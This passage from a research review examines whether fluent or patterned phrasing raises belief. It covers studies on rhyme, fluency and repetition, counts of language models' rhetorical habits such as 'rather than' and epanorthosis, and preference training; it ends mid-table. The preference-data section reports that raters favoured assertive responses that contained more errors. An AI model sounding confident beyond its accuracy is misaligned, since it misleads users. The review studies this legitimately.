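Vogel and colleagues made statements easier to grasp by showing people the same content beforehand, not by improving the wording, so their results are less informative about phrasing. People may have believed the repeated statements because they remembered them. Vogel and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Unkelbach and Rom in which people who had read that *Othello* was Verdi's last opera were faster to judge a later statement that *Falstaff* was his last, but less likely to believe it. Greater ease came with less belief, apparently because the second statement conflicted with what people had just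 read.

Vogel and colleagues reply that response times reflect both how easily people see a statement and how easily they grasp it, and that grasping it easily includes fitting it into what they already know. This reply protects the fluency explanation by broadening the meaning of ease. If ease includes agreement with what a reader already knows, evidence that ease raises belief gives little reason to expect good phrasing to raise it, because rephrasing a claim does not make it agree better with the reader's knowledge.

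### Learning to distrust ease

If people associate ease with truth because easy statements have usually turned out to be true, experience should be able to reverse the association. In *Reversing the Truth Effect*, Unkelbach (2007) reversed it by giving people practice with easy-to-read false statements. The reversal also extended to repetition, as people afterwards judged repeated statements less true than new ones.

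Silva, Garcia-Marques and Mello (2016), in *The differential effects of fluency due to repetition*, found limits to this. They had 45 students judge statements with obvious answers, such as whether a guitar is a string instrument, and told them after each judgment whether they were right. For one group, all the false statements were in high contrast and all the true ones in low contrast. For the other, all the false statements were ones the students had read earlier in the session, and all the true ones were new. Both groups then judged obscure statements without feedback. Students who had practiced with contrast were more likely to call low-contrast statements true, but those who had practiced with repetition were still more likely to call repeated statements true.

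In a second experiment, students practiced with color alone, then judged statements that varied in both color and repetition. Those who had learned to distrust high contrast applied the lesson to color but still trusted repeated statements more than new ones. So people can distinguish one source of ease from another, at least when both vary. Schwarz's account, in which the feeling of ease doesn't clearly indicate its source, may apply better when only one source varies, as in the part of Unkelbach's experiment where the lesson did carry over.

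These results are also hard to explain with a simple version of the Keats heuristic. Clear print presumably remained more pleasant to read than faint print, yet students came to trust it less. If pleasure influenced their judgments, what they had learned about color had a stronger effect.

### Pleasure without ease

Unkelbach, Bayer and colleagues (2011), in *Fluency and positivity as possible causes of the truth effect*, tested the role of pleasure more directly. They wrote 60 false statements, each in a pleasant and an unpleasant version of about the same length and structure. In one pair, the pleasant version was that over 100 people a year succeed in climbing a certain mountain, and the unpleasant version was that over 100 a year die trying. In their first study, 43 students rated the statements on scales from 0 to 100.

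The pleasant versions produced much better feelings than the unpleasant ones, with average ratings of 66 and 27. The average truth ratings, 54 for the pleasant versions and 53 for the unpleasant ones, did not differ reliably. If good feelings had much influence on belief, such a large difference in feeling should have produced a clearer difference in truth ratings.

Within each version, students' feelings and beliefs were weakly related. Among the pleasant statements, those that made a student feel better also tended to seem truer to that student, with an average correlation of 0.23 (1 would be a perfect match). But belief may have caused the feeling, since good news is more pleasing if one believes it. The unpleasant statements fit this reading, because those that made students feel worse tended to seem slightly truer (a correlation of –0.08), the opposite of what we would expect if students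 took pleasure as a sign of truth.

In a second study, students judged whether statements were true, having read some of them earlier. Among students given no hint about whether the earlier statements were true, repetition raised the share judged true by about 28 percentage points for pleasant statements and 26 for unpleasant ones. Unkelbach and colleagues conclude that pleasure does not explain the effect of repetition.

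These studies are compatible with a narrower form of the Keats heuristic, one that concerns pleasure in how a statement is phrased. The students were responding to good and bad news. A reader can enjoy the phrasing of the proverb "Life is mostly strife" and still find its message unpleasant. She might reasonably ignore her feelings about the message when judging whether it is true, yet be swayed by the phrasing.

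In the first experiment by Vogel and colleagues, high contrast raised statements' prettiness ratings by a full point but their truth ratings by only 0.10 points, so visual pleasure affected belief weakly, if at all. The prettiness ratings have a similar limitation, though, because prettiness on a screen is a matter of color and legibility, and elegance of phrasing may work differently.

### When the wording itself changes

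Anything that helps a reader picture a claim should make it easier to grasp. Schwarz describes an experiment in which a photograph of the singer Nick Cave made some people more likely to accept that he was alive and others more likely to accept that he was dead, depending on which claim they were shown. The photograph was not evidence for either claim, but it made clear whom the claim was about.

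Concrete words might help a reader in the same way. In 2010 Hansen and Wänke reported that people judged trivia statements truer when the wording was concrete, as in "The poet C. Dickens wrote the play Miss Sara Sampson", than when it was abstract, as in "The play Miss Sara Sampson is by the poet C. Dickens". (Both are false, since Lessing wrote the play.) They reasoned that "wrote" calls up a vivid action, unlike "is by". The average difference between the two wordings was 0.48 times its standard deviation across participants, but the experiment had only 46 participants.

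Henderson, Vallée-Tourangeau and Simons, in *The Effect of Concrete Wording on Truth Judgements*, repeated the experiment with students in Britain and the United States and then with people online. They published their methods and planned analysis beforehand, had Hansen check the translated statements, and excluded answers that participants said they already knew. Among the 246 students, concrete statements averaged 3.57 on a six-point scale and abstract ones 3.54. Among the 220 people online, the averages were 3.66 and 3.63. Neither effect was statistically significant. They were 0.08 and 0.11, compared with 0.48 on the same measure in the original experiment.

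Both results were also reliably below 0.228, which Henderson and colleagues had set as the smallest effect of interest. They chose this threshold because it was the smallest effect their planned sample had a 95% chance of detecting, not because smaller effects would be unimportant. A gap of roughly 0.07 points, or 1.4% of the scale's range, is still consistent with their figures. Kara-Yakoubian and colleagues found gaps of about that size for mirrored sayings, so the replication rules out an effect as large as the original but not one as small as theirs.

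This is useful evidence because the statements were specific claims of fact, unlike the vague proverbs in the experiments on rhyme. It is weaker as a test of ease of reading, because Henderson and colleagues did not measure how easily people understood each version, and the two versions were about equally long and used equally common words. Replacing "is by" with "wrote" may not make a sentence easier enough to read to affect a reader's judgment.

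For *Rhyme as reason* (2023), Blohm, Dera and Willems measured ease of reading by tracking the eye movements of 54 people as they read 48 Dutch couplets, either in the original form or with the first rhyming word replaced by a synonym. In one couplet, the speaker cannot measure what nobody can know, and *weten* ("know") rhymes with *meten* ("measure"). The altered version used *kennen*, another word for "know". Because *meten* stayed the same, the researchers could see whether a preceding rhyme made it quicker to read.

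Readers rated the rhyming couplets as more meaningful, but their eye movements did not show that rhyme made reading faster in general. One would expect this if readers responded to beauty and not to ease. However, differences in how long readers spent on the critical rhyming words accounted for about 11% of the variation in rhyme's effect on meaningfulness. Blohm and colleagues take this as support for the fluency explanation. It suggests that ease contributes, but other causes and chance variation in the ratings may explain the rest.

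Readers can find a couplet meaningful without finding it true, so the study is only indirect evidence about belief. Reading time is also an imperfect measure of ease, because readers may go back to a rhyme they enjoy, which would hide any time they saved by reading it more easily. *What the eyes reveal about reading poetry* raises the possibility that pleasure goes with longer reading times. It also notes that the unusual words and word order poets often use to achieve rhyme and meter make sentences harder to process.

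Rhyme may not make reading easier by itself. According to Nautilus' *A study on meter and rhyme*, recordings of the brain's electrical activity showed that meter alone made verse easier to process, while rhyme did so only in combination with meter. In the rhyme experiments, part of the lower rating for reworded sayings could come from lost rhythm, because some synonyms disturb a saying's rhythm as well as its rhyme. In "Woes unite enemies", for example, the three-syllable "enemies" replaces the one-syllable "foes".

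### From print to prose

The fluency explanation has the most direct support for the effect of wording, but it probably explains only part of that effect. Speed partly accounted for the higher truth ratings of mirrored sayings, and the reading times for the Dutch couplets suggest the same. In both cases, though, the researchers varied the wording and measured ease without controlling it, so ease may not have caused the higher ratings.

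Other findings suggest that ease of reading is not the only reason. Rhyme did not make sayings easier to understand in the 1999 experiment, and in the German study people preferred the original proverbs for persuasion even though the plain versions were easier to understand. The Keats heuristic could explain this, since the originals may have been more beautiful, but people may also trust anything that sounds like a traditional proverb. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to vary the beauty of new sentences that do not sound like proverbs while keeping them equally easy to read.

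We can infer little about the size of phrasing's effects from results on fonts and colors. Clear print seems to raise truth ratings slightly or not at all, and it acts on the kind of ease that matters less for judgments of truth. But these results don't show that phrasing has no effect. Readers can see that a sentence is in pale yellow and know that the color has nothing to do with its truth. It is harder for them to tell when a sentence is easy to read because of its phrasing, since they usually can't see how the same claim would read in plainer words.

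Discrepancy attribution has the least support, now that Aktepe and Heck have failed to reproduce its main finding about print and truth. It remains largely untested for phrasing, because McGlone and Tofighbakhsh, and later Tonković and Marković, gave each person a mixture of rhyming and plain sayings. A rhyme could stand out as unexpectedly easy among plain sayings, but not among other rhymes. Giving some people only rhyming sayings and others only plain ones would show whether the contrast is necessary. If it is, a uniformly polished text should gain little credibility from its polish, unless readers compare it with clumsier writing from elsewhere.

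## Does a line that is easy to remember gain belief later?

Phrasing has mostly small effects on how true people rate a statement at first, but a striking line might gain belief over time. People may remember it better than a plain one and repeat it more often, so they and others encounter it again. Each encounter makes the line more familiar, and people tend to rate familiar statements as truer. Psychologists call this rise in truth ratings after earlier exposure the illusory truth effect.

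Repetition makes plainly worded statements more believable too. Good phrasing therefore increases belief through repetition only if people recall or encounter the well-phrased version more often, or if familiarity increases belief in it more than in a plain version.

### Does patterned phrasing improve memory?

Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Rhythm is more than just an aesthetic experience*, tested whether rhyme helps people remember, and whether they expect it to. In their first experiment, 64 students in Beijing studied 40 pairs of Chinese words, half of which rhymed. In English, "force" and "horse" would be a rhyming pair, and "pear" and "horse" a non-rhyming one. After each pair, the students estimated from 0 to 100 how likely they were to recall the second word when given the first. They then counted backward in threes for 90 seconds and took the test.

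The students' estimates were 2.3 points higher for rhyming pairs, but the students recalled both kinds about equally well. In a second experiment, 64 other students read the pairs aloud. Their estimates were 5.6 points higher for the rhyming pairs, and their recall was 4 percentage points higher. A later group of 81 students, who also read aloud, expected to recall the rhyming pairs better by 7 points and did so by 5.5.

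The benefit of rhyme did not differ significantly between the first two experiments, so they don't establish that reading aloud increased it. Reading aloud may still help by making people notice the rhyme.

Before studying any pairs, the group of 81 greatly overestimated how much rhyme would help them remember. They predicted an advantage of 15 points, but lowered this to 3.5 by the end of the study phase. They were also worse at predicting which rhyming pairs they would remember than which plain ones, so people can think they have memorized a rhyme when they haven't.

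Memory for word pairs is an imperfect guide to memory for sayings, because the test supplied the first word, which in a rhyming pair reveals the final sound of the answer. Someone who wants to quote "Woes unite foes" a month later has to think of the saying before the rhyme can help her finish it.

Film dialogue is closer to ordinary use. Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and colleagues (2012), in *You had me at hello*, paired lines reputed to be memorable with other lines that the same character spoke at about the same point in the film. This controls for the speaker and the scene, though the paired lines differ in content as well as wording. The memorable lines tended to be more distinctive and more general. A general line still makes sense outside its scene, so people can reuse it, and aphorisms are general by definition. But a line's reputation is not a direct measure of how well people remember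 it, since they may single it out because it is funny or because others already quote it.

### How much does one earlier meeting add?

In a typical experiment on the illusory truth effect, people read a set of obscure statements, then judge the truth of a mixture of those statements and new ones. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026) combined 182 such studies with 31,184 participants, counting only comparisons in which people had encountered the repeated statements once before. On average, people judged repeated statements truer than new ones by 0.37 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.30 to 0.44).

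That figure includes a correction for small studies, which reported larger effects than big ones. This pattern often arises when small studies that find no effect go unpublished. Henderson, Westwood and Simons (2021), in *A reproducible systematic map of research on the illusory truth effect*, had also planned a meta-analysis but decided that a valid one was impossible for the whole literature because so many papers left out the necessary statistics. Ye and colleagues filled the gaps with estimates from the studies that did report them, including standard deviations for 136 of their 366 effects. When they used the lowest and highest reported values instead, the average stayed between 0.35 and 0.44. This suggests that the gaps did not distort the average much, unless the studies with missing figures differ systematically from the rest.

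A value of 0.37 means that if we compared one person's average rating of repeated statements with another person's average rating of new ones, the repeated statements would be rated higher roughly 60 times in 100. If repetition made no difference, this would happen 50 times in 100.

*Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* (Lesche and Stump, 2026) describes a public collection of individual answers from these experiments, which now holds 778,741 answers. In the TED studies that asked for "true" or "false", repetition multiplied the odds of "true" by 1.79. At that rate, a person who would accept 50 of 100 new statements would accept about 64 after seeing the statements before. In studies with rating scales, repetition raised ratings by about 8% of the scale, or about 0.4 points on a six-point scale. These figures may be high, because TED includes only studies with open data, and their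 average effect of 0.70 standard deviations is nearly twice what Ye and colleagues found.

Even half of that 8% would exceed the effect of mirrored phrasing, which ranged from 0.7% to 2.5% of the scale, and would match the effect of rhyme in the Croatian experiment. So seeing a plain statement once before probably adds more to its credibility than an elegant figure of speech does. In experiments that showed people trivia statements up to 27 times, the second showing raised truth ratings a week later the most, and further showings kept raising them by smaller amounts.

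The effect of repetition on belief varies widely in size. From the variation that Ye and colleagues report, we estimate that repetition would fail to raise belief in about one comparison in five, partly because some studies told people that the statements were false. *The truth revisited* (Schnuerch, Nadarevic and Rouder, 2020) reanalyzed the judgments of 1,105 people and found that most trusted repeated statements more, but a minority reliably trusted them less.

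The table gives some of the averages that Ye and colleagues report for different kinds of study.

| Kind of study | Average effect | Number of effects |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary statements | 0.41 | 309 |
| News headlines | 0.17 | 43 |
| Opinions and marketing claims | 0.47 | 12 |
| People first read or heard the statements passively | 0.47 | 73 |
| People first did an unrelated task, such as rating interest | 0.42 | 213 |
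| People first judged whether the statements were true | 0.10 | 78 |
| Same wording both times | 0.36 | 350 |
| Paraphrase the second time | 0.63 | 16 |

When people had to judge a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the later effect of repetition nearly vanished, perhaps because the task brought relevant knowledge to mind. Ye and colleagues cite evidence that this protection fades after about two days. Repetition had a much larger effect on people who read the statements passively, and someone who enjoys a clever line without asking whether it is true is more like them.

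Ye and colleagues found that paraphrases raised belief at least as much as exact copies, although the difference was not statistically reliable. This matters for the proposed chain because a person who remembers a catchy version of a claim may later find a plain version more believable. They did not compare styles of phrasing, so we can't tell from their results whether repetition helps a rhyming saying more than a plain one.

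Familiarity can also come from less than a full statement. Zhang and Schwarz (2020) describe findings that people who had seen only a topic, such as "A hen's body temperature", were more likely to accept a specific claim about it later. However, Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) confirmed that repetition affects belief much less when the sentences are questions. Aphorisms are nearly always assertions, so this weaker effect rarely applies to them.

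The boost from repetition also fades. In *The trajectory of truth*, Henderson, Simons and Barr tested people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. Truth ratings averaged 4.52 for repeated statements and 4.14 for new ones overall, and the gap was smaller after longer delays. Remembering a line repeatedly could renew this advantage, which would mostly fade if people read the line once and forgot it.

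### More evidence, or a lean toward "true"?

Repetition might make it easier to think of things that support a statement, or it might only incline people to answer "true". In *Cognitive processes underlying the repetition-based truth effect*, Stump, Schumacher and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model, a mathematical description of how people make quick choices, to separate these possibilities. In the model, a person gathers evidence until it reaches one of two boundaries, "true" or "false". From the person's answers and response times, researchers can estimate how fast the evidence builds up, how close to "true" the person starts, and how long they spend on other steps, such as reading and pressing the key.

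In the first experiment, 75 people judged statements 10 minutes or a week after the first reading. Repetition made evidence for "true" build up faster, moved people's starting point closer to "true", and reduced the time they spent reading and responding. These effects were weaker after a week.

In the second experiment, 81 people read questions, some of which they had seen before, and judged a one-word answer to each. When Stump and colleagues analyzed only the time after the answer appeared, repetition made people lean toward "true" but did not make evidence build up faster. The faster build-up returned when they included the time spent reading the question, which suggests that people start weighing the evidence as they read.

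So repetition seems to do both. But "evidence" in this model means anything that moves a person toward an answer, including a feeling of familiarity, so a faster build-up of evidence does not mean that the person has found better reasons.

Repetition might simply make people more inclined to believe any statement, true or false. If it also interferes with their use of knowledge, it would make them worse at telling the two apart. *Multinomial Models of the Repetition-Based Truth Effect*, by Schmidt and Heck, reports three experiments that varied the share of true statements in the test. The results suggest that repetition does make people worse at telling true from false, but Schmidt and Heck could not rule out a general inclination to believe as the whole explanation if people's knowledge of true statements differs from their knowledge of false ones.

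### When the reader knows better

Knowing the truth may not protect people from a catchy falsehood. Fazio, Brashier and colleagues found that repetition raised belief even in statements that people knew to be false (*Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth*, 2015). They explained this with a fluency-first model, in which a person who finds a statement easy to process answers "true" without consulting what she knows. In the rival knowledge-first model, she searches her memory for the answer and relies on ease or guesswork only if the search fails.

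Shechter and Klauer (2025), in *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect*, dispute that conclusion. They revised the knowledge-first model to reflect that recognizing a truth is easier than refuting a falsehood. When they applied both models to seven earlier datasets, neither was clearly better, so the older results do not settle which comes first.

They then ran an experiment in which 198 people judged true statements, plausible falsehoods and obvious falsehoods. Repetition raised acceptance of the true statements by 0.37 standard deviations, the plausible falsehoods by 0.25 and the obvious falsehoods by 0.17. The knowledge-first model fit these results, but the fluency-first model did not.

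In a second experiment, 126 students in Germany saw a hint before each statement. For example, they might read that helicopters need fuel and gliders do not before judging whether a helicopter is an airplane without an engine. Helpful hints made the students much more accurate but did not reduce the effect of repetition. The knowledge-first model again matched the results better than its rival, though this time neither matched them closely.

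It is therefore reasonable, but not settled, to think that readers check a claim against what they know before relying on how easy it is to process. The dispute makes less practical difference than it suggests, because repetition slightly raised belief even in obvious falsehoods, and because on either account a reader with no relevant knowledge can only rely on ease or guess. People who ask a language model about an unfamiliar subject are usually in that position.

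### Recalling a line without meeting it again

Recalling a striking line unprompted might have the same effect on belief as reading it again. Ozubko and Fugelsang (2010), in *Remembering Makes Evidence Compelling*, tested this with 24 moderately believable factual statements. Each statement either supported or counted against a further claim, and people used it to rate that claim's accuracy from 1 to 7. The more they trusted the statement, the more it should have moved their rating.

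Some people saw the fact for the first time next to the claim. Others had already read it once or three times and then saw it again. A last group of 42 had read it once and had to recall it. Recalling the fact moved ratings 0.74 standard deviations more than seeing it for the first time and 0.48 more than seeing it for the second time. Recalling it had about the same effect as seeing it four times.

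This is the most direct evidence that remembering a statement makes it more persuasive, but it has another possible explanation. People who have a doubtful statement in front of them can examine it, while people who recall it may retain only the main point. The facts were also not memorably phrased, and because the instructions told everyone to rely on them, the ratings may reflect how strongly people used a fact more than how much they believed it.

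In a 1979 study by Bacon, described by Ozubko and Fugelsang, people gave higher truth ratings to statements they thought they had seen before, whether or not they had. Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2025) report in *On the relationship between recognition judgments and truth judgments* that this link between recognition and belief depends on the state of the person's memory. People might make the same mistake with a newly written line that sounds like an old proverb, and so believe it more, though Bacon's study did not test this.

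Repetition can justify believing a statement more, as Reber and Unkelbach argued. *The Not So Illusory Truth Effect* supports this with a formal model in which people become more accurate by believing repeated statements more, provided that the source usually tells the truth but sometimes makes errors. A second assertion from such a source is some evidence that the first was not a slip. But a person who recalls a line because it is catchy has no new evidence, because nobody has asserted it again. A language model that repeats a mistake it learned in training also provides no new evidence.

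### Keeping the line and losing the rest

Readers can also come to believe a remembered line more if they forget that it came from a poor source or carried a qualification. Stanley, Yang and Marsh (2019), in *When the Unlikely Becomes Likely*, had people read statements with qualifiers such as "certain", "improbable" or "impossible". Two days later, people rated these statements as more likely to be true than new ones, even in three studies where every qualifier had cast doubt on the statement. Further studies suggested that the effect did not depend on whether people remembered the qualifiers.

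In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, by contrast, people later believed repeated statements less than new ones, by 0.57 standard deviations, when qualifiers had marked the repeated statements as doubtful (seven effects). Indications that the source was unreliable lowered belief by 0.73 standard deviations (16 effects). These averages come from few studies and do not adjust for other differences between them, such as the delay before the test. Doubts may lower belief only while people still connect them with the statement. Ye and colleagues mention that the benefit of labeling a source's reliability may depend on whether people recall the label when they judge the statement.

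In a 2022 study described in *Revisiting the Plausibility Effect in Remembering Truth and Falsity* (Ford and Nadarevic, 2025), Vorms and colleagues told people whether statements were true or false and later tested whether they remembered. For plausible statements, people were more often correct about those marked true than those marked false. Someone who has forgotten the label may guess from how plausible the statement seems. If good phrasing makes a statement seem plausible, it could bias that guess toward "true".

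A study in the journal *Cognition* found that people misremember repeated information as something they already knew, according to The Debrief's *Repetition Creates False Memories*. A reader who makes this mistake has no reason to ask where the information came from.

None of these studies compared striking lines with plain ones, so they don't show that good phrasing makes people forget a source or qualification sooner. But people who remember a qualification can still leave it out when they quote, because an aphorism at the end of a careful paragraph makes sense on its own.

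### Following one line through the chain

None of these experiments tracks the full sequence from how a line is phrased, to whether people remember and repeat it, to whether they later believe it, and none uses text from a language model. To test this directly, researchers could give participants striking and plain versions of the same unfamiliar claims and check a week or a month later which ones they recall or have repeated to others. They could then ask participants how true they find each claim in a neutral paraphrase, so that the immediate appeal of the wording doesn't affect the rating.

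Combining the separate results gives a rough estimate of the effect on one person. Suppose good phrasing makes her 5.5 percentage points more likely to recall a claim, as rhyme did in the most favorable of Hu and colleagues' experiments, and recalling the claim raises her truth rating of it by 8% of the scale. Good phrasing would then raise her rating by an average of about 0.4% of the scale, which is smaller than the immediate effect in any of the four experiments on mirrored sayings.

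The gain in belief could be much larger for a line that many people quote, because each person who remembers it can expose others to it. Laboratory studies of individuals don't measure this effect. Text from a chat model may spread differently, since a line in a private conversation reaches only one reader unless she shares it. However, the model may repeat the claim to her in different words, and paraphrases seem to raise belief as much as exact copies do.

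## Do language models write this way more than people do, and does training cause it?

Most of the experiments on phrasing and belief used rhymes, mirrored sayings or plain trivia, but readers who complain about the style of chat models usually mean other figures of speech. In *Why ChatGPT writes like that*, the linguist Gorrie picks out antithesis, which sets one idea against another, often in the form "it's not X; it's Y", and tricolon, a run of three parallel words or phrases. When Gorrie asked Claude for a letter persuading a friend to move to another city, Claude described a district of Portland with the tricolon "walkable, eclectic, and full of character."

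Both figures are old and respectable. Alexander Pope used antithesis in "To err is human; to forgive, divine." Gorrie complains that models use these figures constantly and in their bluntest form, and that a model would turn Pope's line into "Forgiveness isn't human — it's divine."

Researchers have to count rhetorical figures in model writing and in comparable human writing to establish how common the habit is, because a few examples can't show that. A high count would be only a first step toward showing unearned credibility, because the experiments on rhyme and mirroring did not test whether a tricolon or an "it's not X; it's Y" makes a claim seem truer.

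### Three-part phrases in essays

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) compared 225 argumentative texts, 75 each from human experts, human non-experts and language models. The human texts came from magazines, think tanks and sites such as Medium, and all predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Four models from different companies wrote the model texts in answer to questions based on the experts' topics.

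The model texts contained an average of 7.13 three-part parallel phrases, compared with 3.73 for the experts and 4.87 for the non-experts. The model texts were also slightly longer than the experts', at about 105 sentences compared with 93. Per 100 sentences, the models used roughly 6.8 three-part phrases and the experts 4.0, so the models' rate was about 1.7 times as high.

Models did not use every rhetorical figure more often than people did. Their texts averaged 2.28 rhetorical questions, compared with 5.55 for the experts and 5.11 for the non-experts. Bakhshi found no significant difference for aphoristic closing statements or for chiasmus, the family of mirrored figures that includes antimetabole. These two figures most resemble the sayings in the truth-rating experiments. With only 75 texts in each group, the comparison could have missed a modest difference, but it does not support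 the idea that models use aphorisms unusually often.

Bakhshi had a language model label the rhetorical figures and did not check its reliability against human coders. If that model detects three-part phrases more readily in other models' prose than in people's, the measured gap is too large. The models were also prompted to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The magazine writers had no such instructions, and Bakhshi says the prompts may have affected the number of rhetorical questions.

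Bakhshi also proposes an index called form-meaning divergence, which is meant to rise when a text's rhetoric outruns its evidence:

divergence = (R × P) / (G + 1)

R is the number of rhetorical devices per sentence. G is the number of genuine markers of certainty or evidence per sentence, such as "may" or "some studies suggest". P is the number of empty hesitations per sentence, which are phrases that sound tentative but don't tie the claim to any evidence. The average was 0.017 for the models and 0.009 for the experts.

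The formula multiplies R by P, so a text with no empty hesitations scores zero however ornate it is. Bakhshi's own example of overclaiming begins "Without question" and says that lack of sleep impairs attention, corrupts memory and destroys the brain's capacity to retain what it has learned. It appears to contain no empty hesitations, so it would score zero.

The denominator has little influence either. G averaged 0.283 for the experts and 0.242 for the models, which changes the index by only about 3%. P was twice as high for the models, which is enough to explain nearly all of the rise in the index. The index therefore mostly reflects how often a text uses empty hedges, and the separate counts of each figure are more informative about phrasing.

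### "Rather than" in research papers

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026), in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, studied one form of antithesis, "rather than", much more closely. The phrase pairs a claim with an alternative the writer rejects. They counted it in 4,744 papers on language processing from 2019 and 1,821 from January to September 2026. Its rate rose sevenfold, from 0.134 to 0.993 per 1,000 words. The average paper went from 0.65 uses to 8.

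Some of this increase comes from swapping synonyms, since "instead of" and "as opposed to" became less common. But the combined rate of the three phrases still more than tripled, from 0.324 to 1.105 per 1,000 words. The form "X, not Y" also became much more frequent.

Many authors in 2026 probably wrote with a model's help, but nobody knows how much of each paper a model wrote. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore gave models the titles and abstracts of real papers and asked them to write the rest. The table shows how many times "rather than" appeared per 1,000 words in the first drafts.

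| Writer | From 2019 abstracts | From 2026 abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| Authors of the original papers | 0.11 | 1.06 |
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 1.62 | 1.80 |
| GPT-6-sol | 1.98 | 2.24 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.89 | 1.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.72 | 1.06 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.75 | 1.03 |

The GPT figures are based on 200 papers from each year. The Claude figures are based on subsets of 45 and 46 of those papers, where the phrase appeared in the original human-written text at rates of 0.07 and 1.11, respectively.

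The newer models used "rather than" heavily even when they started from a 2019 abstract, so they did not simply copy the habit from the abstract. The two newer GPT models used it in every paper. GPT-4o, from 2024, used it no more than people did in 2019, although its drafts were also far shorter than requested. The cause is therefore not common to all chat models.

The models then revised their drafts in response to a critical review. GPT-6-sol used "rather than" less after revision, but its use of "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77 per 1,000 words in the papers based on 2019 abstracts. A rhetorical habit can therefore continue in another form even when one phrase becomes less common. Zamaraeva and colleagues drafted parts of their own paper with Claude, and report removing ten instances of "rather than" while editing.

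### Other genres and another language

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) compares how often three Claude models and human writers use epanorthosis in seven genres. In this figure, a speaker corrects a statement, usually to replace it with a stronger one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Because a rate that is high for a research paper may be normal for a speech, Boggia divided the rate in the models' texts by the rate in human texts of the same genre. A value of 1 means the models use the figure as often as people do.

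In speeches, the models used the rhetorical figure 2.2 times as often as people did (33.5 uses per 10,000 words against 14.9). In informal answers to questions, they used it less often than people did (1.3 against 8.2). There was no significant difference in the other five genres, which included journalism and argumentative essays.

These results are weak. Chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one for speeches 3% of the time, and one as large as the gap for informal answers 5% of the time, but Boggia ran seven tests and did not correct for that. He acknowledges that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction. The human speeches are also mostly from the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries.

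Errors in the automatic counting may matter even more. When Boggia checked an Italian version of the detector by hand, 82% of its hits in model text were correct, but only 17% in human text. If the English version makes similar errors, the true rates for speeches would be about 27 for models and 2.5 for people, a much wider gap than Boggia reports. The true rates for informal answers would be nearly equal, at about 1.1 and 1.4.

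Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, report larger numbers for the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y". They collected 5,285 answers from five commercial models and found the construction 2.5 to 9.2 times as often as in a collection of human writing. The human writers were answering different questions, so subject matter could explain part of the gap.

Peng and colleagues also asked whether each use had a purpose. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" helps a user who has replaced the CPU without success. It adds nothing if nobody suspected the CPU, or if the answer has already ruled it out. Of the 307 uses by models, 53% were correct but unnecessary in this way, and four were wrong. Of the 33 uses by people, a third were unnecessary. A model assigned these labels, and two human annotators who labeled 100 cases agreed on 77, so the percentages are approximate.

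### How readers react

A phrase can be common and still annoy readers. In the "rather than" paper, two authors read 1,000 uses of the phrase without knowing which papers they came from, and marked the ones that annoyed them. In a random sample from 2026, the first reader marked 11.5% and the second 8.3%. For 2019, the figures were 1.6% and zero. Both readers expected recent uses to be more annoying, which may have made them more alert to the phrase in general, but they could not apply that expectation to particular uses.

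The two readers seldom agreed on which uses were annoying. The first marked 91 and the second 66, but they both marked only 19 of the same ones. A paper with more uses is more likely to annoy a reader. If each use has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a paper with six, the median for 2026, has a 52% chance of containing at least one that does. Zamaraeva and colleagues estimate that 51% of the 2026 papers contain a use that would annoy the first reader and 42% contain one that would annoy the second, compared with about 1% or fewer of the 2019 papers.

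The annoying uses tended to present one alternative favorably and the other unfavorably, as in "meaningful signals rather than artifacts". A model rated how favorably each sentence presented each alternative, from –2 to 2. The two ratings differed by an average of 2.21 points for uses that annoyed the first reader and 0.86 for uses that did not. For the second reader, the averages were 1.62 and 0.94.

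Another type that annoyed readers was the disavowal, in which a writer rejects a stronger claim than the one they are making, as in "a hypothesis rather than a tested mechanism". In one sample, two model coders found no disavowals among 40 uses from 2019, but classified 19 of 67 uses by GPT-5.6-sol as disavowals. Disavowals could plausibly give a writer unearned credibility, because they make the writer look careful even if nobody would have made the stronger claim. But a reader who finds them annoying might trust the writer less. The readers rated only annoyance, so these results don't show which effect is larger.

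### What raters and reward models favor

Preference training could produce these habits if raters choose responses that contain them. An early experiment showed that wording can affect raters even when they are supposed to be checking facts. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) instructed models to answer as if they were either very knowledgeable or unsure. Paid raters, who were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, then marked factual errors. The researchers checked about 60 of the responses of each kind themselves.

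| Style of response | Errors according to raters | Errors according to researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The raters found the fewest errors in the assertive responses, which had the most. Two weaknesses of the study don't easily explain why these counts move in opposite directions. The researchers knew their own hypothesis, and the cautious responses were shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

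More assertive responses also received higher overall quality scores (correlation 0.68). In a separate analysis, factual errors lowered quality scores only a little. Training on such scores could therefore teach a model to sound sure of itself, but Hosking and colleagues offer only preliminary evidence that it does. Llama 2, which had undergone preference training with a reward model, was more assertive than other models of the same quality, but those models also differed from it in many other ways.

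Raters could favor an assertive tone without caring about figures of speech. When the same researchers asked for complex language full of long words, raters did not find significantly fewer factual errors in it than in simple language. Later studies of particular constructions are more relevant to phrasing.

Zamaraeva and colleagues examined four public collections of preference data, in which a person or a model had chosen the better of two responses. They compared the odds that raters chose a response with a given construction to the odds for a response without it, holding length constant. An odds ratio above 1 means that raters chose responses with the construction more often.

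| Collection | rather than | not only … but | X, not Y | not X but Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback (rated by GPT-4) | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.24 | 0.94 |
| Tülu 3 (rated by GPT-4o) | 1.09 | 1.14 | 0.90 | 0.81 |
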